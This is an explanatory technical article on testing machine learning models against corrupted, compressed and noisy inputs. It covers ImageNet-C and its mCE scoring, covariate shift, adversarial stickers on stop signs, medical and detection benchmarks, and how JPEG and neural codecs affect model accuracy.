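# Testing machine learning models on corrupted, compressed and noisy inputs

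## Correct answers, robust answers and the ways an input can change

A machine learning model is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a sentence, and returns an answer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, works out the rules for producing the answer. It learns them from examples, which usually come with a label, the answer somebody has recorded as right. Robustness testing means changing a model's inputs, or gathering inputs from somewhere new, and measuring how the answers change. It is done because a model that does very well on tidy data can do much worse on a photograph from a rainy day or a recording from a busy street, and the usual evaluation does not reveal this.

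The usual way to test a model is to set aside part of the labelled data before training. This part is the test set, and the model's accuracy is the share of it that the trained model answers correctly. The model cannot score well by memorising the test items, because it was not trained on them. But they come from the same source as the training data. If the training photographs are sharp and well lit, so are the test photographs, and a high score on them gives very little reason to expect a high score on blurred ones.

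D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out score as a kind of contract covering a model's overall performance on future data from the training source. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. The 50 models had nearly the same accuracy on clean photographs. On heavily corrupted copies the spread in accuracy was larger, for some corruptions by orders of magnitude, and a model's rank on the clean test was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted ones. Training on clean data had not determined how the network would handle noisy pictures, so that depended on the random seed.

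### Correctness, robustness and the missing answer key

Software engineers have tested programs for much longer than anyone has tested neural networks, and they have exact words for what a test measures. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, carried those words over. Correctness is the probability that the model gets an answer right:

$$E(h) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = c(x)]$$

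Here $h$ is the model, $h(x)$ is its answer to the input $x$, and $c(x)$ is the true label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of future data, meaning all the inputs the model will receive and how often each kind will occur. Testers can't sample future data, so they count the correct answers on a test set instead. Accuracy is therefore an estimate of correctness, and it is a good estimate only if the test set closely resembles $\mathcal{D}$.

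Zhang and colleagues start from the glossary of the engineering association IEEE, which defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". They measure it as $r = E(S) - E(\delta(S))$, where $E$ is correctness, $S$ is the system and $\delta(S)$ is the same system after some disturbance, such as damage to its inputs. A classifier that falls from 95% accuracy on clean inputs to 80% on foggy ones has an $r$ of 15 points, and a larger $r$ means a less robust system. A classifier that is right half the time in any weather has $r = 0$ and counts as perfectly robust, so $r$ is useful only alongside the accuracy itself.

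Both quantities need the true label, and often there isn't one. A test oracle is any mechanism that decides whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the lack of a practical one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem is especially bad in machine learning, because people build these systems to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. A car's camera, for example, records a continuous stream of street scenes that come without labels. Companies pay firms to label such data by hand, which can be expensive. People also disagree about which output is right. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of one true oracle unreasonable, because engineers may expect different results.

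Damaging an input on purpose avoids much of this difficulty. The tester takes a photograph that already has a label, adds fog with a program, and keeps the label. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), which deals with test data for language models that grade answers, explains why mechanical edits are convenient. The tester only has to claim that a known relation (called a metamorphic relation) holds between the original item and the edited one, not that the original answer is beyond doubt. A program can check that relation without judging meaning. For fog, the relation is that the answer stays the same, so the test depends on the old label still being right after the damage.

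### Four things that can happen to a stop sign

A classifier may correctly label a clear photograph of a stop sign. Rain, motion blur or coarse JPEG compression would degrade that photograph regardless of which model classifies it. Each of these changes is called a corruption, and its strength is called its severity. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 19,610 clean images of traffic signs and tested it on snow and rain at five severities. Accuracy fell below 70% under the heaviest snow and to 57.9% under the heaviest rain. In both cases, the network's confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average, so its confidence was a poor indicator of its mistakes.

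Cropping the clear photograph a little closer or brightening it slightly is a harmless transformation, because the sign is as legible as before and the right answer is still "stop". Whether a transformation is harmless depends on the sign, though, since mirroring a "turn left" arrow makes it a "turn right" arrow. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) enlarged a dataset of more than a million sign images with flipped, rotated and rescaled copies, but had to restrict the changes class by class to protect directions, text and numbers.

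An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone has searched for in order to make a particular model fail. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The targeted classifier then gave the wrong answer they wanted in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) extended the idea to plain stickers that go in the same place on any street sign.

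Finally, an unaltered photograph may come from a country whose signs the model never saw in training, where design standards and surroundings differ. This is a natural distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues measured it by withholding all training images from one region and testing on signs from there. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 92.6% on their ordinary test set, 84.6% on Polish signs and about 85% on Slovenian ones. On German signs it scored 94.9%, higher than on the ordinary test set, so a shift evidently does not always lower accuracy. The datasets also differ in their mix of signs and probably in image quality, so these gaps are not purely an effect of geography.

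The categories overlap a bit. Real fog corrupts a photograph, and if the training set contains only sunny scenes, foggy photographs are also a natural distribution shift. Fog added by a program is a synthetic corruption, and its practical advantage is that the image can keep the clean original's label.

### The average case and the worst case

A corruption happens to a model, while an adversary picks the change that hurts most, and the two call for different sums. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the image benchmark ImageNet-C, set them side by side. Corruption robustness is an average:

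$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a clean input, $y$ is its label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution behind the training data. $c$ is a corruption, $c(x)$ is the damaged input, and $f$ is the classifier. $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability that the classifier still gives the right label, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over the set $C$ of corruptions, ideally weighting each by how often it occurs in the world. Suppose a sign classifier scores 90% in light rain and 50% in dense fog, and the rain is nine times as common as the fog. Its corruption robustness is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. With equal weights it would be 70%.

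Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big)$$

The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, and its size $\|\delta\|_p$ must stay within a small budget $b$. The value of $p$ sets how size is measured. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel, and with $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance between the two images. As written, the formula picks the single $\delta$ that does the most harm across all inputs. Attackers can also choose a different $\delta$ for each input, and Zhang and colleagues use this version to define local adversarial robustness. Under their definition, a model is robust at $x$ if it gives every adversarial variant within the budget the same answer as it gives $x$. The model can therefore be robust at $x$ even if that answer is wrong.

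A tiny change to an input can be enough to change a model's answer. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier labelled an image as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After the image was altered, with no pixel changing by more than 0.0078, the classifier labelled it as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than 1% of the range.

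Researchers disagree about which of the two measures matters more. Kohli and colleagues argue for attention to the worst case. Where a single mistake would do serious harm, even a very small failure probability is too high, and random testing will rarely find the failure. They describe navigation agents that matched humans on average but never found the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes, which researchers discovered only by searching for them. But nobody can try every $\delta$, so a search that finds no failures may just be too weak. Many models that looked robust dropped to essentially 0% accuracy once researchers tried stronger attacks.

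*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses the stop sign example to argue against assuming a small perturbation budget. Someone who wants cars to crash can deface the sign as much as they like and has no reason to keep the change small. A safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Classifiers also misread some unaltered signs, and it is far from clear that robustness to invisible changes is worth more of those errors.

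The experiment by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues gives this worry some support. Under the heaviest rain, their network scored 54.0% with adversarial training, which trains it on small worst-case perturbations, and 57.9% without. The experiment covered only one small network and one kind of weather. By contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a different defence helped substantially against common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. A tester who cares about both kinds of robustness therefore has to measure both.

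### When the inputs change and the answers stay the same

Testers who keep the original label on a damaged photograph are assuming covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. In symbols, $P(x)$ differs between training and use, but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$, does not. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and is then given cartoons, in which a cat should still be labelled a cat. Covariate shift differs from label shift, where the mix of answers changes, and concept drift, where the right answer to the same input changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global from local covariate shift. For example, a new camera alters every picture, whereas fog in one valley alters only the pictures taken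 there.

The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) explains that a model can fail even when the right answers stay the same, because the link between input and label may be stable for only some features of the input. A stop sign can be identified anywhere by its shape and lettering, but a model may have come to rely on the colour of the sky behind it, which is not a reliable guide. This explanation loosens the definition, since $P(y \mid x)$ for the whole picture can then change.

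Covariate shift is sometimes harmless. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that a model will also predict well on the new inputs if it can express the true relation and has enough training data, while a more constrained model may fit only the region where most of its training examples lay. Neural networks are flexible enough to express many relations, but D'Amour and colleagues' results with 50 networks suggest that networks that fit clean photographs can treat noisy ones in many different ways.

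The definition is hard to apply to a handwritten 4 so blurred that it might be a 9. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced such cases by adding noise, which thickened the strokes of a 4 until its open top closed and it looked like a 9. In another image, stray pixels filled the gaps in a 5 until it looked like an 8. They define a corruption as a change that preserves the meaning of the input, which seems inconsistent with these examples. The right answer for such images is best recorded as a distribution, say 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. A better model cannot remove it, because it comes from information missing from the picture.

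The shift can still be a covariate shift in this case if "the right answer" means the whole distribution over labels. A smudge that is a 4 with probability 0.6 in training must then be a 4 with probability 0.6 in use. But heavy damage can change that distribution. Suppose a certain shape is always a 9 in the clean set, but noise gives some 4s exactly the same shape, so that of 100 such pictures 80 began as 9s and 20 as 4s. The probability that the picture is a 9 has fallen from 1 to 0.8, so $P(y \mid x)$ has changed and the shift is no longer a covariate shift.

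It is also unclear who should supply the distribution. Islam and colleagues averaged the outputs of a pool of classifiers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked 480 people instead, collecting about six judgements per image. Their annotators agreed unanimously on about 60% of a sample from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, but on only 19% of a set of artificial digits that blend two numerals. For about a third of the blended digits, the annotators' majority answer differed from the label a model had assigned. This is a reason to be wary of using classifiers as a stand-in for human readers, although blending digits is different from blurring them.

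This limits the score a model can reach. If 60% of a set of identical smudges began as 4s, a model that always answers "4" is right on 60% of them, and no model can do better. Some of the 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs in the heaviest rain may be ambiguous in the same way. In the study by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, a different training method reached 70.2% on that test, so at least 12 percentage points of the plain network's errors were avoidable. Finding out how many of the remaining signs were still legible would require asking people to read them.

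## Corruption benchmarks and how they are scored

If one group tests its traffic-sign network in light rain and another tests a rival network in heavy fog, their scores don't show which network is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that researchers would all test on the same corruptions and couldn't choose only those their own method handled well. It became the standard test of corruption robustness for image classifiers, and many later benchmarks copied its design, including some of its weaknesses.

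### Building the test set

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, which are kept out of the training set. Each type has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to extreme. Each image therefore has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label.

The corruptions fall into four groups. Noise imitates faults in recording an image. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise arises because light comes in discrete particles, and impulse noise, a scatter of stray coloured pixels, can come from bit errors. The blurs imitate bad focus, frosted glass, a fast-moving camera and a camera moving rapidly towards its subject. The weather group consists of snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in daylight. In the digital group, JPEG compression and pixelation (which happens when software enlarges a low-resolution image)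 come from image processing, but contrast depends on the lighting and the object's colour. The group also includes elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture, and Hendrycks and Dietterich name no physical cause for it.

Where they could, they added random variation, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the "Gaussian noise" images also contain a little compression damage.

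Researchers may train a network on ImageNet photographs and any other data, but they should not train it on the 15 test corruptions. The benchmark is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions, and a network trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Cropping, mirroring and other kinds of noise are allowed during training, and four spare corruptions are available for tuning a method before testing. The rule relies on researchers' honesty, and it has become harder to follow now that models train on huge collections of web images, many of them already blurred or compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's prediction stays the same through a series of tiny changes to an image.

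### From 75 error rates to one score

Some corruptions are much harder than others. The reference model for ImageNet-C is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Averaged over the five severities, it mislabelled 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. The result is the corruption error:

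$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Here $\bar{E}_c(f)$ is the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A second score looks only at the errors that the damage adds:

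$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

$E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on undamaged images. If the errors at the five severities are summed instead of averaged, the clean error has to be subtracted five times, as the formula in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) shows. The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

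The two scores can disagree about which model is better. Suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions, noise and brightness, and these are the error rates in percent, already averaged over severities:

| Model | Clean | Noise | Brightness | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 20 | 63 | 30 | 60 | 68 |
| B | 36 | 72 | 42 | 75 | 51 |

Model A's corruption errors, measured relative to the reference model's error, are 63/90 = 70% for noise and 30/60 = 50% for brightness, so its mCE is their mean, 60%. Model B's are 80% and 70%, so its mCE is 75%. Relative mCE uses the increase in error over clean inputs instead. Noise adds 43 percentage points to Model A's error and 50 to the reference's, a ratio of 86%. Brightness adds 10 and 20 points, a ratio of 50%, so Model A's relative mCE is 68%. Model B's error rises by only 36 points for noise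 and 6 for brightness, which gives ratios of 72% and 30% and a relative mCE of 51%. Lower scores are better, so Model A beats Model B on mCE but not on relative mCE.

For choosing a model to use on damaged photographs, mCE is the useful score because it shows which model makes fewer mistakes. Relative mCE helps researchers tell whether a new design has made networks less sensitive to damage or just better at recognising things in general. It is a bad basis for choosing a model. Model A is a better choice than Model B, whatever their relative mCE, because it makes fewer mistakes in every column of the table. A program that gave every picture the same label would have a relative mCE of 0, because damage could not make it any worse.

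### The 2019 results and the position since

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the two scores to ask whether seven years of progress in image recognition had made networks more robust. These are some of their results:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
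| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter while relative mCE hardly moved. Multiplying the published scores by AlexNet's errors shows that AlexNet got about 79% of the corrupted images wrong and ResNet-50 about 61%. Corruption added roughly 35 points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement. It didn't explain all of it, since DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 improved on both mCE and relative mCE. Effective robustness, a later measure, builds on the idea of comparing a model's performance with what its clean accuracy predicts.

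ImageNet-C error scores have fallen a long way since ResNet-50. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the image model of that name, compares leading models by freezing each one and training a simple classifier on top. It reports error scores of 19.6 for DINOv3, 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 as an mCE and about 61 as a plain error rate, so the improvement is large on either scale. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a score of 45.3 for OpenCLIP, a large model trained on web images, but that test used smaller inputs, which may account for part of the gap between OpenCLIP and the newer models.

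Clean accuracy predicts corruption robustness less well among these newer models. DINOv3 has slightly lower clean accuracy (88.4%) than PEcore (89.3%) and SigLIP 2 (89.1%), but the best corruption score of the three. SigLIP 2 nearly matches PEcore on clean images but scores more than seven points worse on corrupted ones.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C has become so easy that it no longer separates strong models. Recent models' scores levelled off on a simplified version with 16 categories, and some of the progress may reflect training data that already contained similar corruptions. The gap between scores of 19.6 and 30.0 suggests that the full 1,000-category version can still separate some leading models.

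### What the weights assume

Each of the 15 corruption types contributes one fifteenth of the mCE, though ideally its weight would match how often it occurs in the world. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, which affects far more photographs. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the score even for a camera inside a warehouse, where they may never occur. The five severity levels also have equal numbers of images, which treats them as equally common. Whether level 3 fog is as strong as level 3 blur is a separate question.

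A benchmark can also count nearly the same ability several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, tested for this by training one copy of a network on images with one corruption and a second copy on images with another. Two corruptions overlap if training on each helps with the other. They found that the three types of noise overlap heavily, and that noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlap. A method that helps with texture damage therefore scores better on many of the corruptions in a benchmark.

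Laugros and colleagues then split the benchmark into two groups: eight corruptions that overlap a lot (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. ANT, a training method that uses noise, cut a ResNet-50's average corruption error from 81 to 60 on the first group, but only from 73 to 68 on the second. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simple edits, reached 66 on the first group and 65 on the second. Over all 15 corruptions, ANT has the lower average error, at about 64 against 66. AugMix would have the lower average if the first group had less than a third of the total weight. Which method is better therefore depends on the kinds of damage a user expects, which mCE does not take into account.

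Any corruption missing from the list has a weight of zero. Laugros and colleagues tested two such corruptions, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it. A network trained with DeepAugment, a method that had improved the scores of both groups, had a higher corruption error than the standard network, at 60 against 53 for borders and 72 against 63 for squares.

### How the reference model bends the scale

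Dividing by AlexNet's errors changes the weights again. An extra percentage point of error adds 1/56.5 to the corruption error for brightness and 1/92.3 to the one for impulse noise, so a brightness mistake counts about 1.6 times as much as an impulse noise mistake. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented models are tested on only two corruptions, Gaussian noise (on which AlexNet's error is 88.6%) and brightness. The first model has error rates of 60% on noise and 30% on brightness, and the second has 52% and 36%. The second has the lower average error, 44% against 45%, but the first has the better mCE, 60.4 against 61.2.

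The relative score is more easily distorted because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error. JPEG compression added only 17 points to that error, compared with 49 for impulse noise. VGG-11, which has a much lower clean error, made about as many mistakes as AlexNet on compressed images, yet its relative corruption error for JPEG was 174. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a relative error of 229 on JPEG, which alone raised its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

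Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, and later papers have replaced or dropped their AlexNet baseline. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses 19 corruptions and a baseline with 100% error, which turns mCE into a plain average error rate. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) drops AlexNet and uses only severities 2 and 5. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the formula to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, using 49 corruption types and a different reference model. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, Qwen3-VL-30B made 62.9% as many errors as the reference. Although both figures are called mCE, this one is not comparable to the 62.2 that ResNeXt-101 scored in 2019.

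A simple remedy is to report the unnormalized error rate alongside the mCE, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. The same paper notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so even unnormalized error rates from two papers may not be strictly comparable.

### Failures inside a good average

A model's average accuracy across corruptions can stay almost the same while its accuracy on one type drops sharply. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, with a version that a method called TDA adjusts during testing. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, CLIP's accuracy is 25.7% and the adjusted version's is 25.8%. But under Gaussian noise, accuracy falls from 13.0% to 9.6%, so the adjusted version loses about a quarter of the correct answers. Accuracy also falls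 under shot and impulse noise. Gains on other corruptions, such as a rise from 33.0% to 38.8% on pixelated images, offset these losses in the average. The separate noise results matter to anyone using the model with a cheap camera in poor light.

The average can reveal harm that a test on noise alone would probably miss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a denoising filter to images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspected that the filter had removed fine detail from images that were not noisy, which outweighed the benefit on those that were. It therefore makes sense to publish the average with the score for each corruption, and to name the worst one. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) gives the same reason for looking beyond averages in forecasting, which is that a method can lower the mean error and still leave one severe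 failure.

### Detection, driving and medical images

Object detectors have to locate objects as well as name them. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions and five severities to three detection datasets, including Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. They reported the mean score on corrupted images, and that mean as a share of the score on clean images, instead of using a reference model.

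Faster R-CNN, a detector, scored 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on corrupted ones, keeping about a third of its performance. On PASCAL VOC, a set of simpler images, it kept 60%. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects, so the same corruption may reduce accuracy more when a pedestrian occupies only a few pixels. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the newer detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR also lost accuracy steadily as corruption increased. Other researchers have extended the design to infrared cameras and to pairs of corruptions, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) records. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers many detectors but tests them only at severity 3, so its averages are not comparable with averages over all five levels.

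Medical images need different corruptions from everyday photographs, because weather effects such as snow don't occur in them. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) uses corruptions chosen separately for each of 12 medical datasets. Pathology slides get stain deposits and air bubbles, while photographs of skin lesions get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. *MedMNIST-C* also replaces ordinary error with balanced error, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, however rare. In a two-class test where 95% of patients are healthy, a model that always predicts "healthy" has an ordinary error of 5% and a balanced error of 50%.

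A network can lose less accuracy than the baseline on average and still get a worse relative score. With AlexNet set to 100 and lower scores being better, VGG16 scored 93.0 on the absolute measure but 114.0 on the relative one. VGG16's balanced accuracy fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5% to 65.9%, while AlexNet's fell by 15.8, from 78.7% to 62.9%. The likely reason for the worse relative score is that it averages ratios, so a corruption that barely affects AlexNet has a tiny denominator and can dominate the result.

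An earlier pathology benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), divides a model's error on corrupted images by its own clean error, rather than using AlexNet as the reference. This ratio can also mislead. If corruption raises one model's error from 2% to 6% and another's from 20% to 40%, the first model's error triples while the second's only doubles, so the second looks more robust. Michaelis and colleagues instead measure the share of clean accuracy a model keeps, which is 96% for the first and 75% for the second, so the first looks more robust. Both scores are relative, and a reader needs the four underlying error rates to interpret either.

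Rankings of networks on photographs do not necessarily hold for medical images. ResNet-50 was clearly better than AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but it was the least robust of the five networks that Di Salvo and colleagues tested on medical images, with an absolute score of 131.5. They suggest that the size of the training set may be responsible, as some of the medical datasets have fewer than 1,000 training images.

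## Lossy compression and resizing

People compress files deliberately, to make them smaller and quicker to send. Lossless compression, as in a ZIP file, stores repeated material more compactly and allows the original to be recovered exactly. Lossy compression also discards information, which no later program can recover. A codec is a program that compresses and decompresses files, and designers of lossy codecs try to discard whatever people are least likely to notice.

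Lossy compression can cause a model to make errors even when the file looks or sounds fine to a person. A model learns whatever helps it predict the labels, which may include faint details that people overlook, and a codec may remove or alter those details.

### One block of pixels through JPEG

JPEG separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution, because people see fine colour detail poorly. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Take a block of brightness values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), in which all eight rows look like this:

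103, 101, 111, 109, 119, 117, 127, 125

The surface gets brighter from left to right and has faint vertical stripes. JPEG rewrites the block as a sum of wave patterns, a step known as the discrete cosine transform. A block has 64 patterns, but because these rows are identical, only the eight that vary from left to right matter. Their strengths are

$$F_0=\sum_{x=0}^{7}(p_x-128),\qquad F_u=\sqrt{2}\,\sum_{x=0}^{7}(p_x-128)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\quad(u=1,\dots,7)$$

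where $p_x$ is the value of pixel $x$ and $u$ is the number of half-waves across the block. $F_0$ depends only on the average brightness, while $F_7$ measures the finest stripes. This step loses almost nothing, since the strengths are enough to rebuild the pixels.

The loss comes from the next step, in which JPEG divides each strength by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. The divisors below, from the example table in the JPEG standard, are mostly larger for finer patterns, where people notice errors less.

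| Half-waves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | −112 | −68.6 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 21.2 |
| Divisor | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| After division | −7 | −6.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Stored | −7 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied back | −112 | −66 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the block's 64 stored numbers are not zero, and long runs of zeros take up very little space. To open the file, a program multiplies the stored numbers by the divisors, adds up the waves and adds 128:

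103, 104, 108, 112, 116, 120, 124, 125

The gradual brightening remains, but the stripes are gone. No pixel has changed by more than 3 levels out of 255, so few people would see a difference. A model that had learned to distinguish two fabrics only by those stripes could no longer tell them apart.

The quality setting scales the divisors. In common JPEG software, quality 90 reduces the last divisor from 61 to 12, and the stripes remain. Quality 10 makes the divisors so large that the average brightness of this block changes from 114 to 118. The brightness of neighbouring blocks changes by different amounts, which is why heavily compressed photographs show a grid of squares.

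### Audio codecs and neural codecs

MP3 and similar audio codecs cut the sound into short overlapping slices, convert each slice into frequencies and round the results. A loud tone can hide a quieter one at a nearby pitch, so the codec rounds the quieter tone more coarsely or drops it.

Neural codecs learn their rules from examples. One network, the encoder, turns each slice of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces that list with the closest entry in a learned table, or codebook, then uses another codebook for the remaining error, and so on. It only has to store the positions of the chosen entries, from which a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the sound. Tseng and Harwath (2025), in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, give the maximum bitrate as

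$$R = f_N \cdot k\log_2 C$$

where $f_N$ is the number of slices per second, $k$ the number of codebooks and $C$ the number of entries in each. With 75 slices, 8 codebooks and 1,024 entries, that is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second, or 6 kbps.

Neural image codecs work in a similar way but can fail differently from JPEG. JPEG leaves visible squares, while a neural decoder may replace missing detail with something plausible. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) warns that this can change the meaning of small details in a picture that still looks good. Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts*, searched about 350,000 images and collected 46,440 faults, including corrupted text, in places that a conventional codec had handled well at a similar file size. Human viewers confirmed the faults, so these at least were visible to someone looking for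 them.

### Do models depend on what people miss?

Early evidence suggested that JPEG compression mostly does not reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy began to fall only below JPEG quality 10, where the damage to the image is usually obvious. Blur and noise reduced accuracy far more.

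Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could tell from those numbers alone which of six JPEG settings the researchers had used. It was right more than 80% of the time with some encoders trained on pictures and captions, compared with 17% for guessing. The numbers from these encoders evidently contain traces of compression that people often can't see.

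Ramos and colleagues then checked whether the traces affected the predicted labels. They labelled each test photograph by finding the most similar training photographs. When all the training photographs had one JPEG setting and the test photograph had another, accuracy was only slightly lower than with matching settings. For some encoders, it fell much further when training photographs of the wrong classes shared the test photograph's setting and those of the right class did not. This arrangement is artificial because it required a different training set for every test photograph.

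A milder version can arise by itself if most of the bird pictures in a collection come from one website with its own JPEG setting. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recompressing ImageNet so that an image's JPEG setting partly indicated its class. When the link was strong, a ResNet-50 did worse on ordinary test photographs and better on test photographs compressed in the same pattern. A weak link caused no noticeable drop, and the link in the original ImageNet is weaker still. Training with random blurring, colour changes and greyscale conversion made networks much less sensitive to these traces.

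Worry about compression seems justified mainly where compression correlates with the correct label. Deepfake detection is a likely case. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) points out that detectors can mistake the edges of JPEG blocks for signs of forgery, and social networks add such edges to genuine photographs too.

Current vision-language models still struggle with heavily compressed images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine open models on more than a million images from 11 codecs. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy, and the losses depended on the task. On SEEDBench, a broad set of questions about images, StableCodec, a neural codec that generates plausible detail, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by an average of 4.5 points, while JPEG lowered it by 18. On OCRBench, a 1,000-image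 test of reading text, StableCodec lowered the score by 662 points and JPEG by 335. The two codecs produce files of different sizes, but the reversal suggests that compression can preserve an image's general content while losing its text.

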